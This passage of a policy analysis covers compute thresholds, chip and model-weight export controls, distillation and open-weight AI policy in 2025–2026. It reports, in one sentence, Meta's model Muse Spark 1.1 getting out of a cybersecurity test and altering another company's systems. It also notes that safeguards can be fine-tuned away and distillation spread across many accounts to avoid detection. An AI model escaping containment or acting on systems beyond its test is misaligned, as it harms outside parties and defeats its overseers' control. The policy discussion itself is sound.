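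A single threshold also can't track several capabilities. The revoked executive order dealt with this by setting its lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained on biological sequences. Such a narrow threshold covers few unrelated developers, so it is a more practical way to target a fixed capability than lowering the general threshold. It still misses tools such as AlphaFold, which took far less compute.

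### Testing what a model can do

A capability test directly measures whether a model has reached a fixed level of capability. If the concern is that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a trial with novices is much better evidence than a count of operations. Anthropic concedes in its proposal that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

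If a law applies only to models that show certain abilities in a test, every developer has to test its model to find out whether it is covered. The test also comes after training, when thieves may already have an opportunity to steal the weights, and a weak test can miss an ability that a patient user would find. This is why Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to test.

For cheap models, a government can do much of the testing itself. AISI and CAISI already evaluate the leading open-weight models after release, without needing the developer to do anything. They don't need to examine all 740 developers' models, because the few that score well on general tests are the most likely to be dangerous. This testing wouldn't stop a release, but defenders would learn from it when they had no more time to prepare. Testers could still miss a narrow tool, such as one for predicting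 toxins, since nobody would expect it to do well on a general test.

### Rules for large developers

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have since argued for entity-based regulation, in which a company has duties because of its size or spending, and those duties cover everything it does with advanced AI. The existing laws combine company size with compute. California's $500 million test applies to large companies only if they have also crossed the compute threshold.

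This approach suits rules that target frontier systems. A developer that learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute will usually spend the savings on more research, so its budget stays large even if its training runs shrink. The rules could also cover the developer's internal models and security, and they would still apply if progress came from something other than training compute, as METR found it did at Anthropic. Ball's objection to compute thresholds is also weaker here, because few companies would give up growth to avoid writing a safety report.

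A revenue test misses a company that has raised billions from investors but doesn't sell anything yet, and it might cover a supermarket chain that trained one large model. Anthropic's alternative test, spending $1 billion a year on research and development, would cover the investor-funded company. Both tests would miss a secret military project and a small developer with a cheap, dangerous model. Anthropic can easily bear the costs of its own proposal, but at these levels so could any competitor it covers.

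### Duties on large-scale inference

A government could also impose duties on companies that run models. The revoked executive order came close by requiring companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example. That rule covered training clusters, but a similar one could cover clusters for any use, and a company with a million chips would still be covered if it found a better algorithm. Like a rule for large developers, this approach suits governance that tracks the largest frontier systems.

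More detailed duties could apply to how those chips are used. *Beyond Training* examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. Cloud companies could, for example, check who their largest customers are and keep records of what they run. This is harder than checking customers who rent chips for a months-long training run, because inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, and reading them intrudes on people's privacy.

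These methods work best on companies that cooperate. *Beyond Training* finds none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs its own models. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model. The methods are much less effective against open-weight models on private machines. The owner of an eight-chip server sends no requests to a cloud company, and any rule that covered clusters that small would also cover ordinary businesses.

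## What export controls can and cannot restrict

Compute thresholds bind only the developers a government can regulate. American lawmakers can't make a company in Beijing publish a safety framework, but they can try to limit what it obtains from abroad. An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before supplying certain goods or information to a foreign buyer. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips, the remote use of those chips in overseas data centres, and AI models.

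Controls on chips and on remote use of them limit how much computing power a rival can assemble, so they suit governance that tracks the frontier. A control on a model withholds a fixed level of ability, but only until someone publishes an equally good model, so it too protects little except the frontier.

### A cluster and a single server

Suppose two buyers want to evade a ban on AI chips. One is building a cluster of 300,000 chips, and the other needs a single server with eight. The first buyer has to bring in 37,500 servers. If they travel in shipments of 100, and the authorities catch one illegal shipment in twenty, the chance that all 375 get through is

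(1 − 0.05)³⁷⁵ ≈ 0.000000004

or about one in 200 million. The second buyer has a 95% chance. The cluster would also need several hundred megawatts of electricity and an order worth billions of dollars, both of which are hard to hide. The server needs about 10 kilowatts, which an ordinary office can supply.

Fairly weak enforcement can expose almost anyone who tries to build a frontier-scale cluster in secret, but it barely inconveniences someone who wants one server, which is enough to run a very good model. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, more than twice what a trillion-parameter model needs. A buyer who can't get H200s can use a larger number of older chips.

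Chip controls may still affect cheap capability indirectly. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and if they had fewer chips, their models might arrive later for everyone, including criminals in other countries. Controls aimed at China's largest training runs could then lengthen the adaptation buffer.

### From the first chip rules to the H200

The United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, first required licences to send the most advanced chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. It wanted to stop foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and using it to model weapons. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more countries,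 and to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operate. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need for training and running models at scale.

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its rating is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance per unit of area.

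These early controls rested on the view that even a few advanced chips could help a foreign army. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration added a different kind of control with the rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but exempted most buyers in 18 allied countries and territories. It kept the existing restrictions on China. Most other countries could buy chips up to a limit, and companies with approved data centres could install more.

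The limits for approved companies rose every quarter, from the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s per country in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set them to allow clusters that lagged about 12 months behind the size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. The limits were explicitly tied to the frontier and had a timetable for increases, which the compute thresholds in European and American law lack.

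The Diffusion Rule never had a chance to work, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, the same month most companies would have had to start complying. The announcement created confusion about the older controls on Chinese companies' foreign operations. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that this left a gap in the controls for about a year, and that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped through it. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds that the licence requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. BIS said this in guidance in June 2026, which did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

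Meanwhile the government had relaxed its rules on direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, covers the H200, equivalent chips and weaker ones. Officials used to refuse licences for these chips by default, but they now decide each case on its merits. The law firm Pillsbury lists several conditions. An independent US laboratory has to test a sample, the buyer has to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive.

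The volume condition keeps China's supply of each product below that of the United States, but it doesn't limit cluster size. If American customers received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could receive 500,000, more than the cluster in the example above needs. China may not want that many. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing wanted its AI companies to spend their money on Chinese chips and so discouraged them from buying H200s, even though the H200 is better than anything they can buy at home.

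### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train its model in a Malaysian data centre, on chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to Shanghai.

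The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap through a licence requirement for chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The official text applies wherever the data centre is located, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restriction as covering data centres inside the embargoed countries.

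The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. A data centre that takes on these customers later, using chips it already owns, also needs a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because the bureau considers them less of a threat to national security.

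A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The table converts this limit into H200s and compares it with the limits in the Diffusion Rule, which applied to countries other than China.

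| Limit | What it covered | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Computing power supplied to Chinese companies by one data centre or a linked group | 760 |
| Diffusion Rule, small purchases | One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule, country allocation | Ordinary licensed purchases by one country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, approved company | One company's chips in one country, early 2025 | 40,000 |
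| Diffusion Rule, approved company | One company's chips in one country, 2027 | 320,000 |

The new limit of 760 chips is far below the size of a frontier cluster, but it is 95 times the size of the eight-chip server. If each H200 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run achieves 40% of this, a company with 760 chips would need about 52 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. It could complete a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about seven and a half months, and Kimi K2.5 scored as well as Grok 4. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the limit and still train a model that would have been at the frontier in the summer of 2025.

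A customer could also rent chips from several unconnected data centres, since the rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, adds up chips only within a single data centre or a linked group. This would work well for running many copies of a finished model but poorly for training one large model, because chips used for training have to exchange results constantly. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more than large deployments, although the bureau mentions both.

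The rule covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to affect a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. It also doesn't appear to cover a data centre filled with Chinese chips made without American technology.

Enforcement may matter more than these gaps. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That would pay for 300,000 chips at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server, but it is unclear how many, if any, reached China.

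The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The calculation about smuggled servers assumes that a government acts when it catches someone, but a government that wants a trade agreement may hesitate to stop even a large buyer that is easy to notice.

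### Weights above 10²⁶ operations

The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would presume against granting a licence unless the weights were going to one of the 18 allies. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those allies could use an exemption if they protected the weights against theft. The requirement did not affect customers who used a model over the internet.

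The bureau gave two reasons for such strict treatment. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's abilities permanently, and anyone who copied the weights once could send them around the world. Both reasons concern a fixed capability, yet the bureau regulated only models near the frontier. It expected foreign developers to keep producing strong general-purpose models, which would make controls on anything behind the frontier ineffective.

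Models with published weights were exempt. The bureau knew of none that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and thought the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now. Someone who fine-tuned an open model was also exempt if the extra training stayed below 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a specified training total, whichever was higher.

The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal a model when a better one was free. In effect, the control applied only above

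max(10²⁶, C)

where C is the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model. As open models improved, C would rise and the control would cover fewer closed models. The line would follow the frontier without anyone having to amend the rule, but the developers of open models would decide how fast it moved. If a Chinese company published a strong enough model, it would free every weaker American model from the control.

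The wording was ambiguous because the compute needed depends on the methods used. If C means the 6 × 10²⁴ operations that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, it is far below 10²⁶, and Grok 4's weights would still require a licence even though an equally capable model was free to download. If C means the compute that Grok 4's developer needed, the exemption would cover models up to about Grok 4's size. The second reading fits the bureau's explanation better. Exporters could classify their own models or ask the bureau, so its guidance would probably have settled which reading applied.

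None of this was tested, because the administration did not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule keeps a few parts of the framework for chips but removes the control on model weights.

### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

The government did briefly control two American models in June 2026, by a different route. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

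Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). According to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026), the immediate cause was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

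Two weeks later the government eased the controls. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and restored access for its foreign staff. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, ending what Cybersecurity News (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Anthropic then gradually restored access to Fable 5 and released Mythos 5 to American organisations.

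The order's legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the second power concerns particular countries, and the order covered every foreigner. The order also treated remote access to a model as an export, although three of the bureau's opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had led companies to believe that it wasn't. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

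The order was a blunt way to pursue either target. It kept a frontier model away from foreign armies for 18 days, but also from American hospitals and banks. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day. It was not good enough to replace Mythos 5, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, followed 145 days after the order. Even if the government had kept the order in force, attackers would have had a comparable open model in less than five months, unless losing access to American models had slowed Moonshot down.

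Graylin and Rosenwasser think the episode did lasting damage by teaching foreign customers that they can lose access to American AI overnight. They see GLM-5.2's release, and one by the city government of Rio de Janeiro a day later, as responses to the order. The order may have influenced the timing and marketing of these releases, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to build. The order's effect on research is a more serious problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Many will have since become citizens or permanent residents, but an order that stops even a minority of engineers from using their own company's model could slow the frontier developer it is meant to protect.

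### Copying through ordinary accounts

Distillation gets around all the controls on hardware, because a follower that copies a stronger model's answers needs few chips. Suppose a company has bought the ten billion tokens of answers in the earlier example and uses them to retrain a model with 32 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations

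which a single eight-chip server could perform in about a week at 40% of full speed. The company can download the model it starts from.

The US government issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026, but an advisory is only a warning, so any restriction still depends on the companies that sell access or on a new legal requirement. Companies can close suspicious accounts, but the copying can look like ordinary work. If the follower spreads its ten billion tokens over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, each account receives 100,000 tokens a day, which is less than a busy programmer might use, and costs $250 in total. The seller would have to recognise that the accounts are connected, perhaps from their payment details or the pattern of their questions.

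The government could instead require a licence to sell Chinese companies access. That would be easier to justify than the June order because it would cover fewer people, but it would raise the same question of whether access is an export. Sellers would also have to verify who their customers are, including those who buy through an intermediary in another country.

Restrictions on distillation have to work before the follower publishes its model, because a developer can't control weights it has published (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Other developers can then distil the open model without buying anything from an American company. The restrictions can therefore lengthen the capability lag by slowing the first copy, but they can't do much about later copies.

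### What the controls have achieved

Supporters of chip controls can point to signs that China is short of computing power. In *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, James (June 2026) reported that Beijing wanted 80% of the project's chips to be Chinese, and that the 2028 timetable might be too ambitious for the country's chip factories. Chinese models still trail the frontier, and Chinese training runs appear to be much smaller than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's main model of December 2025 was trained with less than a hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4.

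Chinese developers trail by less than their compute would suggest. Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much compute as GPT-5. If efficiency triples each year and everyone learns new methods at the same time, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 2.1 years behind. Even if efficiency improves tenfold a year, it should be a year behind. Most measurements put the lag at three to seven months. Better engineering, distillation, tuning to benchmarks and undisclosed computing power could each explain part of the difference.

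The controls may still have worked, but the published lag of a few months is not enough to tell. It could be what remains of a much larger handicap, and with more chips the same engineers might have caught up completely. It could also be the normal delay between a leader and its followers, in which case the controls have added very little to it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls backfired. They say the gap narrowed during three years of increasing restrictions, and that scarcity forced Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. As evidence that these models succeeded, they cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

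The OpenRouter figures are good evidence that Chinese models have become popular with its customers, but price can explain much of that popularity. The figures also leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is harder to support the claim that the gap narrowed, because published estimates of the lag show no clear trend. Chinese companies have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier, which is impressive but doesn't show that they are catching up.

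Their argument about incentives is stronger. A company that can't buy more chips has an unusually good reason to get more from the ones it has. If it publishes its methods and weights, the savings spread to everyone. Controls meant to hold back China's largest training runs might therefore have made existing capabilities cheaper around the world, which would not help someone concerned about a fixed level of capability. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese companies would have economised anyway. Compute is expensive for every developer, and American companies have improved their efficiency too.

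The history of the rules makes these effects nearly impossible to separate. Chinese companies could rent foreign chips until November 2026, smugglers may have supplied others, and chips bought before a restriction keep working for years. American officials tightened the rules, stopped enforcing one of them and then relaxed another. Chinese officials also discouraged purchases that the United States had begun to allow, so even a perfect measure of China's chip shortage would not show how much of it American policy had caused.

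The capability lag also does not measure how many copies of a model a Chinese developer can run, which may be where the controls have their largest effect. Benchmarks test one copy at a time, so a Chinese model can score nearly as well as an American one even if its developer can run far fewer copies. That difference matters most to someone worried about military superiority or automated research. A chip shortage in China does not limit how many copies run elsewhere, though, because American companies can host a Chinese open-weight model on their own chips.

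The rule on remote access could provide better evidence in 2027. If Chinese developers depended heavily on rented foreign chips, their training runs should shrink after February, and their next models should arrive later or perform worse on private tests. If neither happens, and the data centres have stopped serving them, remote access was probably less important than the American government believed. Researchers would have to check carefully that the data centres had stopped, because the results would look the same if companies were evading the rule.

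## What policy on open-weight models can change

Compute thresholds and export controls mostly act on a model before its weights are public. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model without paying to train it, and no regulator can take it back. According to a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters fill about 1,000 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over two hours.

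Running the model still costs money. Those weights would barely fit in the memory of a server with eight H200 chips, so a user would probably want two servers, whose 16 chips would cost about $640,000 at $40,000 each. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. Publication gives everyone the same model, but a company with a million chips can run 62,500 times as many copies as the owner of two servers.

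A release therefore spreads a fixed capability much more than it changes who leads. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) argues that publishing China's best models changes little, because most people lack the compute to deploy them at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has the compute, already has stronger models. This is a good argument about dangers that require many copies of a model, but it doesn't apply to an attack that requires only one.

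Publication can also affect the frontier indirectly. Rival developers can study a published model, build on it and distil it, and competition from free models may reduce the income that leading developers use to fund their next training runs.

### What a release adds

The danger of releasing a model depends on what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. An analyst has to identify a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show evidence that open models add to the risk, judge how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

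The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration applied the same test in a July 2024 report that President Biden had requested by executive order. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the publication of weights, and advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew. Both conclusions are now outdated because they predate open models that can build sophisticated cyberattacks, but the test still makes sense.

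What an open-weight model adds is best measured against what attackers could already get. By that standard, GLM-5.3 added a great deal. It could do little that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't, but only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview.

Each further release at the same level adds less. Suppose that any one open model would suit 80% of would-be attackers, independently of the others. The kth comparable release then gives the ability to an additional share of

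0.8 × 0.2ᵏ⁻¹

The first release adds 80%, the second 16%, the third 3.2% and the fourth 0.6%. The fourth developer can truthfully say that withholding its model would make almost no difference, and so can the third if it expects the fourth to publish anyway. But a rule restraining all four would have made a very large difference, so a test applied to one release at a time can miss their combined effect.

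Critics also worry that small increases in risk can add up across releases. Suppose a regulator allows any release that increases the number of people able to carry out an attack by no more than 5% compared with existing models. Twenty releases that each add 5% would all pass, but together they would multiply that number by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. The regulator could instead compare each release with what was available on a fixed date, but it would eventually block models that give attackers nothing new. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argues that without much better rules each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". That is a fair complaint about any release whose effects nobody has measured.

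### Options before and after publication

Most of the proposals for open-weight models would affect one of the two quantities much more than the other.

| Option | Effect at the frontier | Effect on a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Open and closed developers have the same duties | Cheap models spread freely |
| Exemption for open models | None if, as in Europe, the largest models don't qualify | Less paperwork for smaller developers |
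| Testing before release | Can find a new danger while one company still controls it | Can prevent the first release of an ability, if every developer takes part |
| Delayed release | Lengthens the leaders' advantage | Lengthens the adaptation buffer until someone else publishes an equal model |
| Safeguards built into the weights | Little | Raises the cost of misuse |
| Liability safe harbour | Rewards large developers that test | Little for developers beyond the reach of the courts |
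| Ban on use by domestic firms | May protect the leaders' income | Little effect on criminals |

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from preparing the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and to companies building on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer has to release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use.

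The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, but the law would not presume that a model like Kimi K2.5 does. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer also loses the exemption if its licence requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, because large hosting businesses have to negotiate their own agreement with Moonshot (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The exemption saves small developers some work, but it gives regulators no information about what a cheap model can do.

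Testing matters more for an open model because the developer can't withdraw it after release. Suppose an untested model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a month of testing would catch half of the harmful models. If the developer is about to publish the weights, that month prevents $100 million of expected harm. If the developer only sells access and could withdraw the model after 5% of the harm had occurred, it prevents $5 million. A month's delay that costs between $5 million and $100 million is therefore worthwhile only for the open model.

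Testers also have to examine the model attackers will use, which may not be the one the developer submits. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a joint report by two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A useful test would therefore include fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals and giving it good tools.

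MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, defends safety reviews of open models against those who consider them pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by distilling or fine-tuning them. This is only partly convincing, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect what customers submit and close their accounts. His argument about accidents is better. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a cybersecurity test through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor. An ordinary business that downloads the successor has no reason to strip its safeguards, so it benefits if Meta has fixed the problem before release.

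Delaying a release works only until another developer publishes an equally good model. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3 for six months from August, defenders would have gained about three months, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. That time could have been useful, since maintainers were still working through thousands of Anthropic's reports, but a longer delay would also have needed Moonshot's cooperation.

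Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model resisted relearning the material through 300 million tokens of further training. At six operations per parameter per token, that much training takes

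6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about nine hours on one modern chip at 40% of full speed. The result is encouraging compared with safeguards that people can remove in minutes, but a patient attacker could afford far more training than that. The model could also still use dangerous information that someone put into the prompt.

Anthropic mentions a related approach, modular training, which it has worked on with the company AE Studio. This approach aims to confine risky knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can leave out. It is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model can be useful to most people without knowing how to enhance a virus, whereas hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming ability. That may be why Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro fell short.

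A liability safe harbour would protect a developer from lawsuits over later misuse if it had passed specified tests. This would reward testing, but a weak test would give a careless company immunity. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect American developers from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would deliberately make American capability cheaper while protecting the frontier models that the companies kept closed. Neither kind of safe harbour would much change the decisions of a Chinese developer with no American business to protect.

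### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Washington began to argue about whether Americans should be allowed to use it.

American officials were already considering ways to discourage companies from adopting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, listed security warnings, regulatory pressure and limits on government purchases. Sharma mentions a possible executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting the models. Officials also considered adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to a foreign company. Listing Moonshot alone wouldn't stop downloads, since Americans can still download models from Zhipu, which is already on the list.

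On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, using export-controlled Nvidia servers it accessed through Thailand. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions were possible. As Truth on the Market points out, the alleged misconduct was fraudulent access and chip smuggling, neither of which depends on publishing weights.

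Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that OpenAI signed days later. The signatories wanted officials to distinguish distillation, which every major developer uses, from unlawful copying, and to address the copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Nvidia sells chips for running models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them, so both profit when open models spread.

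In Anthropic's reply, Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that publishing weights necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted to settle the question for each sufficiently capable model, open or closed, through mandatory testing.

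Amodei also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. MacCarthy thinks a ban could work if it applied only to models that had failed a safety test and covered the companies that distribute and run them. Most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run large models on rented servers, and American law can reach many of the companies that provide these services. Such a ban might deter casual criminals, but a determined one could still get a single surviving copy from a foreign server and run it on private hardware.

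The House committees, which had spent seven months examining why companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models, also feared that American businesses would come to depend on software whose developers answer to Beijing. They warned that the models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Limiting domestic use could address both worries, because the company using the model is the one at risk. But it would have almost no effect on how cheaply anyone else could obtain the capability.

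### Whether open models discourage investment

Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, responded to Kimi K3 by calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", according to Truth on the Market. He meant that they slow AI progress by discouraging investment in frontier models. For example, a new model might earn its developer $1 billion a month above running costs until a free equivalent appears, and nothing after that. The developer could recover $12 billion of development costs with a 12-month lead but only $4 billion with a four-month lead, and investors who expected the shorter lead would put up less money.

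Truth on the Market replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Customers may keep paying for a closed model that is more reliable or easier to use, and a free model can bring its developer other business. Revenue from Moonshot's own paid service has reportedly tripled since Kimi K3's release. Cheung and Wang report that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, although DeepSeek had published a strong reasoning model that January. They might have spent more without the competition, but spending that high is hard to reconcile with a severe effect on investment.

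The evidence is clearer that openness discourages investment in the companies that practise it. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because they give their main product away. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Ball's second prediction was that a world dominated by open models would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Hedlin's plan would leave the developers private, but it suggests that the best open models may need public money.

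If Ball is right about investment, people who fear loss of control might welcome the effect, because it would slow the development of the systems that worry them most. But they would also have to accept existing capabilities reaching more people sooner. People who fear a Chinese military lead would probably be less pleased, since the Chinese government could keep paying for a secret model after private American investors had lost interest.

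### Where American policy stands

The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by the start of December 2026, and American developers did not need federal permission to publish their own. Officials discussed new Entity List designations in July but had not made them by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation. AI companies were taking their own measures. Anthropic, for example, stopped customers from editing conversation history, a method of extracting its models' reasoning.

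Congress's restrictions apply to the government's own purchases and systems. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. The administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, which MacCarthy attributes partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. The omission is strange because mistakes in open-weight models are the hardest to correct.

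The House committees' November report was the most recent major federal document on the subject. Its recommendations fall into five groups: build an American alternative, find out which models organisations are running, share information about threats, penalise illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. An inventory of models would help a hospital replace a faulty one. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but one that was equally capable and open would not keep the capability from attackers.

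### What Beijing has signalled

No American rule can recall Kimi K3 or stop Moonshot from publishing a successor. The supply of strong open models depends heavily on the Chinese government, which has supported their release but has not committed to supporting it indefinitely.

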